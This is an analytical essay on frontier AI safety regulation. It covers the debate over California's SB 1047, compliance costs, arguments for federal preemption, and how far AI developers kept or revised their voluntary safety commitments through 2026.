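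Anthropic's idea of tying a developer's liability after a catastrophe to the quality of its plan is a partial remedy, but it brings back the uncertainty because a court would have to decide what a good plan looked like.

SB 1047 tried to combine the two approaches by letting developers write their own protocols but holding those protocols to a standard of reasonable care, the part opponents called vague. It is hard to see how any law could avoid this choice. A law with no minimum standard allows empty plans. A general minimum, such as reasonable care, leaves developers unsure what it requires. A precise minimum would tell them, but it might require the wrong test or soon be out of date.

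### Testing standards in late 2026

Developers have more guidance now than they had in 2024. NIST published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and a revised draft in January 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations that meet basic scientific standards and, in many cases, to bring in independent evaluators. Developers and courts can also compare many more company frameworks than they could during the debate over SB 1047.

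Much of this guidance covers how to test a model rather than what result should stop its release. The European code, for example, leaves each company to define the levels of risk it will accept. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), says that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and has yet to decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be. It also describes an "evidence dilemma," in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies and governments that wait may leave society exposed. Anthropic and Wiener had a similar disagreement in 2024.

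Progress has probably been uneven across risks. Ziosi and colleagues reported that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Developers can test for such abilities fairly directly, by giving a model a practice network and seeing whether it breaks in. They cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they rely on safer substitutes and estimate what the results imply about the real risk.

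The 2024 complaint is therefore weaker, but parts of it still hold. A developer can no longer plausibly claim not to know what serious testing involves, and a court applying "reasonable care" would have many more examples to compare the developer's conduct with. The complaint remains strong against a law that would set one numerical limit for every model, because there is still no general agreement on where that limit should be, but SB 1047 contained no such limit.

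## The cost objection and the call for a single federal rule

One reason opponents gave for rejecting SB 1047 was that developers unsure of what the law required would have to pay for legal advice. OpenAI argued instead that Congress, rather than the states, should write the rules for frontier models. A company that had promised to test its models could make either objection without arguing against testing.

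### What a law adds for a developer that already tests

For a developer that already tests its models, the only burdens that matter to the codification argument are those the law adds: outside audits, filings, legal review, any delay these cause, and the loss of some freedom to change or stop the testing.

Suppose two developers have each trained a model for $200 million and promised to spend six weeks and $6 million testing it. The careful developer keeps its promise, while the careless one spends only a week and $1 million and tells no one. A law then requires the full tests. Each week of delay costs either company $4 million, and legal review takes half a week. These figures and those in the table are invented.

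| Extra cost of the law | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | $1 million | $1 million |
| Filings and records | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Lawyers' fees | $1 million | $1 million |
| Half a week's delay for legal review | $2 million | $2 million |
| Tests it had been skipping | None | $5 million |
| Five more weeks of testing before release | None | $20 million |
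| Total | $4.5 million | $29.5 million |

The law costs the careful developer about 2 percent of what it spent on training, and the careless one about 15 percent. Most of the careless developer's cost comes from doing what it had already promised to do. It can hardly admit this in public, so it would probably complain about red tape. The careful developer might make the same complaint with more justification. Legislators could not tell the two complaints apart unless they asked each company which costs it objected to.

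### The freedom to stop

The table leaves out the lost freedom to cut tests, which is harder to price. Suppose the careful developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that a rival will get ahead and lead it to cut its tests to the careless developer's level. Cutting them would save $25 million, so the freedom is worth $2.5 million a year. If the developer were certain that it would never cut the tests, the freedom would be worth nothing.

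A developer's objection to losing freedom is therefore the best evidence of whether its promise is sincere. Sincere and insincere developers pay about the same for an audit, so an objection to audits is weak evidence of insincerity. But a developer minds losing the freedom to stop testing only to the extent that it thinks it might stop.

It could have innocent reasons for thinking so. Researchers might find a better test, or the danger might turn out to be smaller than feared. SB 1047 allowed for both, since a developer could have rewritten its protocol, and reasonable care requires fewer precautions when the danger is smaller. A developer might also fear that its rivals would skip the tests and overtake it. A law that also binds those rivals removes much of that fear, though California could not have bound a Chinese company that did no business there.

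SB 1047 would mainly have taken away a developer's freedom to take less than reasonable care and to be the only judge of what reasonable care was. A sincere developer could still mind having a court judge it.

### How large was the burden?

Anthropic said the amended bill was probably a "feasible compliance burden for companies like ours," but qualified this with "in light of the importance of averting catastrophic misuse." So it was weighing the burden against the benefit, and it gave no figure. It expected the provisions it still disliked to be manageable if state officials were judicious. It also warned that if people came to associate safety rules with "burdensome or illogical" ones, that would be one of the worst things that could happen to the field, and it thought the bill's supporters had underrated this danger until very late.

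*How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, tried to estimate such costs for a narrower federal proposal, which would have required AI developers to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security. It compared the official estimate of 333 hours of work in the first year with estimates from three chatbots. Claude's was 1,140 hours, Grok's 380 and ChatGPT's 280. The study concluded that official estimates were systematically too low, although ChatGPT's estimate was below the official one.

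The study prompted each chatbot to act as a compliance officer at an affected company. A version of the study on the forum LessWrong, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S*, calls compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable," and the three chatbots' estimates, which varied fourfold, give little reason to think otherwise.

Still, even the highest estimate is small for a frontier developer. At an assumed $200 an hour, 1,140 hours would cost $228,000, or less than a quarter of one percent of a $100 million training run. But that estimate covers only reporting, not delay or lost freedom, and SB 1047 would have added a yearly audit and much more detailed records.

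### Startups and adapted models

A cost that Anthropic could absorb might ruin a company with twenty employees, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both said the bill threatened startups. Wiener replied that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A company that can spend that much on one model can also afford an auditor, so opponents had to show that the bill would hurt smaller companies indirectly.

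Engine (2024), an advocacy group for startups, tried to show this in a letter to Wiener on 6 August. It accepted that the bill would at first apply to very few developers, but argued that steep penalties would discourage companies from building or publishing large models. This would hurt startups, many of which buy access to other companies' models or adapt free ones, because competition among developers lowers prices and improves quality.

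This could happen only if the extra cost were large enough to change a developer's plans. A few million dollars would rarely stop a company from training a $200 million model. But fear of liability might stop it from publishing the weights, and startups that build on free models would then lose something valuable. That risk is probably the best part of Engine's case, although it concerns liability more than the cost of compliance.

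Engine also worried that the bill might regulate startups for adapting someone else's model. The legislature largely dealt with this later in August by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on the adaptation.

Engine's argument about the thresholds was weaker. It expected computing to get cheaper and thought regulators might lower the thresholds to catch more companies. But a model had to exceed both the computing threshold and the cost threshold, and regulators could not have lowered the cost threshold on their own. If the price of computing halved, a model that had cost $150 million to train would cost $75 million and fall outside the bill.

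Any threshold creates a problem for a company about to cross it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, made this point about a later proposal, comparing audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" for startups entering the frontier. These requirements protect the companies already there, which have lawyers and safety teams. The burden matters less for a startup that has just raised $100 million for a single training run.

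Later legislators responded to the startup objection by exempting small companies. The heaviest duties in SB 53, the law California passed in 2025, fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The objection is now mostly about where to set such thresholds. OpenAI, Google and Meta were always too large to raise it on their own behalf.

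### OpenAI's argument for federal rules

OpenAI could argue for a single federal rule on its own behalf, and its letter of 21 August 2024 relied on that argument. It gave three main reasons. Chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies understand best. Experts are scarce, and if states competed for them, the federal government would have fewer. A "patchwork of state laws" would also slow innovation and weaken America's position against China. In OpenAI's view, states could still legislate on narrower matters, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

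These reasons barely challenge the first three premises of the codification argument. OpenAI affirmed the first when it said its safety commitments reinforced what it already did. It did not dispute the second, that the bill's safety duties stayed within those commitments. Its complaint about a patchwork of laws bears on the third, because complying with many laws costs more than complying with one, but a single state law does not create a patchwork by itself.

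A company can test its models carefully and still believe that California is the wrong government to require it, so opposing a state law in favor of a federal one does not make the company insincere.

Federal agencies have classified knowledge about weapons that California lacks. But the bill left the testing to developers, and Anthropic pointed out that California could use guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, which was working with AI companies on national security risks. California would have needed some experts for the bill's nine-member board and for the Attorney General's office, which is a real but modest burden in a small field.

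The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how the laws differ. If one state requires incident reports within 15 days and another within 72 hours, a company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. Complying with both is harder if the states define an incident differently or require different audits of the same model. The worry about competition with China counts against regulation by any American government, because a federal safety law, like a state one, would burden American companies but not their Chinese rivals.

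The federal alternatives OpenAI named in 2024 were also much weaker than SB 1047. The company had endorsed bills to give the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, expand researchers' access to computing, and improve AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required developers to test anything.

### Would Congress act?

Wiener replied that he too would prefer Congress to act, but doubted that it would. He added that California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had followed OpenAI's reasoning.

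Anthropic wrote to Newsom on the same day as OpenAI and took much the same view as Wiener. It said that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government, but it feared that action by Congress "simply will not occur in the necessary window of time." It thought serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years. More than two years later, Congress has still not required frontier developers to test their models.

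A state can also pass a law that applies only until a federal one replaces it. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in June 2025 that states pass narrow disclosure rules that would give way to a federal standard once Congress adopted one. A company that objected to SB 1047 only because it was a state bill could have asked for such a clause. OpenAI did not ask for one in its 2024 letter.

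Amodei was arguing against a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The proposal included no federal safety rule to replace the state laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill in July 2025. A company can therefore support preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, without wanting a federal rule.

The following month Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. It campaigns for a national approach to AI and against separate state laws. Andreessen Horowitz was being consistent, since it had not promised to run safety tests and had opposed SB 1047 on several other grounds.

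### OpenAI's 2025 letter

By August 2025 California was considering SB 53, and OpenAI had softened its position. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom to accept the European Union's code of practice or a federal safety agreement as compliance with state rules, but not to leave frontier safety to the federal government. He also wanted smaller developers exempted from rules that large companies could more easily bear.

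Lehane's main complaint was now duplication. He wrote that the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California." If so, OpenAI had already agreed to do much of the work California wanted, and a state law would add costs mostly through differences in paperwork. This was close to Wiener's third premise. A law that accepted the same documents as the European code would have removed most of those added costs without excusing anyone from the duty.

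The letter also weakened the national security argument. The European code covers chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI was willing to answer to officials in Brussels about them. Lehane still argued that states could not do tests that need classified information. That is true, but California could have left those tests to federal experts and still required a published safety plan.

One of his two routes to compliance, the European code, has detailed requirements and is backed by a regulator. The other, a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency, might contain very little, and the company would have helped to write it. If California had accepted any such agreement, a developer might have satisfied state law with another voluntary promise.

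### Attempts to override state laws

Since then, the federal government has tried harder to remove state AI laws than to replace them. The table lists the main steps.

| Date | Step | What it would do to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive order | Set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and deny some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
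| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement | Treat some as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Bar new duties on AI developers in three areas |
| September 2026 | Unpublished Senate draft | Override state AI laws and create a federal duty of care |

None of these is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, had contested each of the executive branch's moves. The group's director, Alan Butler, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He has a strong case, because preemption generally requires an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorized an agency to make.

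Executive pressure can still have an effect. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original by the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. But states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

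### A federal bill to support

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which gave companies that had asked for a federal rule a bill to support. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with obligations that depend on a developer's size, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Audits and incident reports were among the parts of SB 1047 that companies had only partly promised.

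In return, states could not impose their own new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that that draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

TechNet, an association of technology executives that had opposed SB 1047, said America needed a federal framework and welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation," but it did not endorse the federal bill. A trade association has many members to satisfy, so its response shows little about any one company. Still, the response was cool, even though the industry had told California to wait for this kind of law.

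OpenAI went further in June 2026, when it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal legislation. It proposes that Congress model a national law on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, then override the states, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism." According to Khan, who reproduced and annotated the text, the blueprint includes yearly outside audits and, unlike SB 1047, a compulsory federal evaluation of models before release. OpenAI wrote that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments."

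This is the best evidence that OpenAI meant what it said in 2024. A company that only wanted to avoid legal duties would have had little reason to propose so many of them. But Khan pointed out that the federal evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Khan also said Congress might override the state laws before anyone had worked out the federal tests, leaving developers subject to neither for a time.

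The blueprint is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier view of what states should do. In 2024, OpenAI wanted states to keep to matters like deepfakes. But *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, July 2026) praises state safety laws as steps toward a common baseline. California's SB 1047 could have been the first such step.

OpenAI may have changed its mind, or it may have disliked SB 1047 for reasons it left out of its letter. The law firm ZwillGen noted that SB 53 omitted several of SB 1047's stricter requirements, including yearly audits, full shutdown capability and penalties tied to the cost of computing. OpenAI now proposes audits itself, so the audit requirement is unlikely to be why it opposed SB 1047.

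Anthropic has been more protective of state laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month as OpenAI's blueprint, argues that publishing safety practices is no longer enough and that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal. That proposal would let the government block a model that failed its tests. Anthropic (2026) also wants any preemption to be narrow and does not want companies that comply with federal rules to be shielded from liability under state law. This position is consistent with its doubts about Congress in 2024, although it now wants the government to do much more before harm occurs than it wanted then.

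### Congress in late 2026

Some Republican leaders think a federal rule is unnecessary. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies in September that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This is close to the redundancy argument, though Johnson relied more on what companies could do than on what they were already doing. Trump called the concern about AI a "hoax" and said the government already had great power over the companies.

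At the end of that month, leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed an approach that favored self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). That endorsement is awkward for any company at the meeting that had opposed SB 1047 because it wanted federal rules instead.

Other Republicans took positions closer to Wiener's. Senator Thom Tillis wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first, and then Congress "could codify some of" the results. Senator Josh Hawley applied the codification argument to the government's own testing. He said federal officials were already testing some models informally, and he wanted a law to "firm it up" so that the testing would continue.

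The Senate draft went further than the FRONTIER Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would allow the government to block the release of unsafe models. The negotiators included the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. A duty of care and a way to stop a release had been among the most disputed parts of SB 1047, so moving the subject to Washington did not end the disagreement. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

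The House had done no better. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The present Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will have to start again in the next one, when Democrats will control the House.

Trahan already changed her approach in November, when she proposed "floor preemption," under which a federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. This would address Anthropic's concern that a weak federal law might displace a strong state one, but it would not give companies the single rule they have asked for since 2024, because California could still require more than Congress did.

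## How binding the voluntary promises proved to be

When House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves, the leading developers had been making public safety promises for more than three years, long enough to see how well they kept them.

A promise can bind a company without any law behind it, because a company that breaks its word may lose customers, staff and investors. How tightly it binds depends on four things:

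1. Specificity: is the promise precise enough that the company could clearly break it?
2. Visibility: can outsiders tell whether the company is keeping it?
3. Revision: can the company rewrite it without anyone else's consent?
4. Consequences: what happens to the company if it breaks it?

A mortgage does well on all four criteria because the borrower owes a fixed sum on a fixed date, the bank notices a missed payment, the borrower can't change the terms alone, and the bank can take the house. A New Year's resolution to exercise more does badly on all four.

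### Rating Anthropic's promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next safety level. This was about the firmest promise any developer made.

Anthropic's policy was fairly specific about level 3. It described the security and red-teaming that a level 3 model needed, so Anthropic would clearly have broken its promise by releasing one without them. The policy was much less specific about level 4, because Anthropic had not yet written those rules.

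Outsiders had little way to check whether Anthropic was keeping its promise. They would notice if it released a model but not if it started training one, and Anthropic itself ran the tests that determined a model's level. It could also revise the promise with its board's approval, after consulting the Long Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic had created. The policy set no penalty for a breach, though Anthropic would have risked its reputation and perhaps a claim under consumer law that it had deceived the public.

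Even this promise was strong only on specificity, and only for level 3. SB 1047 would have improved visibility and consequences the most, through its audits, records and penalties, but it would still have let Anthropic rewrite its own protocol.

### Scores against the White House commitments

The White House commitments were mostly less specific than Anthropic's policy. To check whether companies had kept them, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outside experts red-team its models. They answered each question for all 16 signers, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They counted only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024.

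The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 percent.

The results on safety testing were worse than the overall average suggests:

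| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Red-team with outside experts | 8 |
| Red-team with the company's own staff | 7 |
| Publish the safety evaluations | 5 |
| Cover every risk on the White House list when red-teaming | 2 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 |

Every company described what its model could do, which it would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the listed risks, and only they had evidence of sharing information with the government.

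A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have run tests without publishing them. It may also have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, the area with the lowest average score. (The paper gives that average as both 17 and 23 percent, because it lists Palantir among the companies with zero but gives it full marks in a table.) A lack of public evidence is harder to excuse when the company promised to publish something. Even then, some companies' models may not have been powerful enough for the commitments to apply.

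Other scores were too generous because companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labeling them. Without the four labeling questions, the average falls to about 47 percent.

Two of the researchers independently scored every company, and at first they disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, partly because the commitments were so ambiguous. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children," a commitment so vague that it would be hard to break. Meta got the point for its partnership with Thorn, a group that fights child sexual abuse, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of such abuse.

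### Late reports and missing frameworks

Promises to publish something are the easiest for outsiders to check. The Seoul signers promised to publish safety frameworks by the February 2025 Paris summit, and several developers promised regular reports on their models. The table shows how some of these promises turned out.

| Company | Promise | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Published frameworks in February 2025 | Kept |
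| xAI | The same | Published a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August | Late |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI | The same | METR's index listed no framework from them | Broken |
| Google | Report on each significant new model | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its safety report about three weeks later | Late |
| OpenAI | Publish safety findings with each frontier model | Published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 | Disputed |
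| Anthropic | Publish a risk report every three to six months | Published reports in February and August 2026 | Kept |

Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, though the public could already use it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so needed no separate report. A day after releasing it, OpenAI renewed its promise, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), to publish findings "with each frontier model release." OpenAI alone decided which models counted as frontier, so the promise was less specific than it looked. But the company had published findings for six earlier releases, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

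In a progress report just before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) also described a new board committee with the authority to delay a major release over safety concerns. OpenAI's 2023 framework did not contain this safeguard.

The companies that were late faced criticism but no penalty. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments, which nobody had the power to enforce.

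### A number just below two

A company can publish a report on time and still mislead its readers. Outsiders usually can't check whether it has, but in 2026 Anthropic let METR compare public and private versions of one of its risk reports.

The August report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the company's best estimate was also just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative.

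The difference mattered because some of Anthropic's promises depended on that number. Under the version of its policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic had to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report once its models could fit two years of AI progress into one year.

On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra, a METR researcher giving a personal view, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met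 the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

METR could correct the public account only because Anthropic had given it access. Anthropic also kept the right to redact what METR published. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a review of another part of the same risk report, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it made no redactions.

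In February, Anthropic said that its models did not yet require outside review, but it sought reviews anyway. The company can choose its reviewer and redact parts of the reviewer's report, but this is still much better than no outside review. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to update the public version.

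The August report also revealed a lapse in one of Anthropic's main safeguards. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It is unclear whether this broke the company's policy, which since October 2024 had allowed lighter safeguards for internal use and for "sufficiently trusted users," a group that might include contractors.

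The public learned of the lapse because Anthropic disclosed it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi, who had been skeptical of these reports, praised the company for revealing much that it did not have to, assuming it had not left out the worst.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

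A rival might release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, with no filters to prevent this. If OpenAI then kept an equally capable model off the market, someone who wanted the weapon could use the rival's, so OpenAI would lose customers and protect very few people.

This argument is reasonable but has two weaknesses. A second dangerous model can still add to the danger, for instance if the authorities force the first one offline. OpenAI would also judge whether it had met its own conditions while losing business to a less careful competitor. The promise to announce any adjustment is the most useful condition, because outsiders could then dispute OpenAI's judgment.

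Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop treating persuasion as one of the framework's risk areas. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other rules, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version separates the precautions the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious list for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

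Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. It no longer promises to delay in a close race if even one rival lacks strong safeguards.

Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. Its tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. The political climate had also turned against regulation. And some of the protections that future models would need were more than any single company could provide. For example, the research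 organization RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible."

These reasons rested on an argument about competition. Anthropic wrote that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

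Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen," so it withdrew the promise before it ever had to pause for that reason. While the promise was in force, Anthropic appears to have kept the part that mattered most in practice. In May 2025 it activated level 3 safeguards for some models even though it was not certain they had reached the threshold. It later described the cost to the company as reasonable, which supports Wiener's claim that a developer can do this work without great hardship.

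Anthropic had already made smaller changes. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as an automatic trigger for level 3 safeguards, and it extended the longest interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level in advance. In May 2025, the month it activated its level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

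Anthropic published a reason for each change, and some are good. For instance, it found that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. But the changes made the policy hard to rely on. Anthropic lists four versions that took effect between February and May 2026 alone.

### The critics' answer

*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported on a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts." According to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the same four companies had also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of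 their models.

Axios pointed out that several of the reviewers shared the institute's concerns, which is a reason for caution about the grades. These ranged from a C+ for Anthropic to failing marks for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The reviewers' views matter less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a published policy.

Some critics accepted that a company that paused alone would fall behind, but worried about what would happen if every company reasoned this way. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments again. The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now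 considered any developer's safety promises worthless.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought less had been lost, because Anthropic's policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already do. In her view, the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety."

The broadest attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges." Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center cited the withdrawn promise to pause and also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

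The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible. The center was not a neutral organizer, because its political arm had sponsored SB 1047, which Anthropic had asked the legislature to narrow, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, had advised Anthropic's competitor xAI.

The signers were right that Anthropic had weakened its pledges, but "quietly" is not a fair description of the February change, which the company announced in a public post explaining its reasons. The charge about lobbying is partly fair if it covers SB 1047. Anthropic's requests weakened the bill, but the company then cautiously supported the amended version, unlike OpenAI, Google and Meta.

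More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, but it did not visibly hurt the share sale. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, the most any company had raised in its first public sale of shares, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. Investors may even have preferred a company without a promise to pause, since a pause could cost them a great deal of money. If so, customers and staff, rather than investors, would have to punish a developer for dropping such a promise.

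### Breaking a promise and withdrawing it

Anthropic announced the change to its policy, which was better than breaking its promise without notice because it gave legislators, customers and its own staff a chance to respond. The company had also reserved the right to revise the policy from the beginning, so revising it did not break it.

A promise to pause is meant to hold a company back when pausing becomes expensive. If the company can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, the public gets little protection from it, even if the company announces the withdrawal honestly. The critics who called the change a breach were wrong about the terms of the promise but largely right about how little anyone could rely on it.

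Given this distinction, the clear breaches since 2023 look fairly minor. Three Seoul signers published no framework by the deadline, and a few other companies published documents late. Several companies kept their promises to publish frameworks, and Anthropic put its level 3 safeguards in place. Companies changed their most important promises, which were about holding back dangerous models, mostly by revising them openly.

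This count probably misses some breaches, because outsiders notice a late report much more easily than a skipped test. For example, the former OpenAI employees who accused the company of releasing GPT-4 in India against its own procedures relied on what they had learned while working there.

### What competition changed

Wiener had predicted that companies would change their promises as they got new leaders and new competitors. He was right about competitors, since OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival behaves badly, and Anthropic gave its rivals' behavior as a central reason for withdrawing its promise. New leaders had little to do with the changes, which both companies made under the same chief executives who had made the original promises.

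Competition seems to have weakened developers' promises to hold back models much more than their promises to test them. This is unsurprising, because testing takes some money and perhaps a few weeks, while a developer that pauses indefinitely could lose its place in the market.

The companies' promises have also come to depend on one another. Suppose two developers each promise to adopt strong safeguards once the other has them. Both could keep their promises without adopting any. Anthropic's new policy is better because it includes some precautions that the company plans to take whatever its competitors do, but its promises to delay a model have a similar weakness. In a close race, they apply only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors are being careful, and those competitors may be waiting for the same evidence about Anthropic.

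A law that bound both developers would remove this problem, so Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its promise is also a reason to write safety practices into law. Anthropic concluded much the same in its new policy, writing that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations was probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. SB 1047 would have done only part of this, because it did not require anyone to pause training and would not have bound foreign developers that did no business in California.

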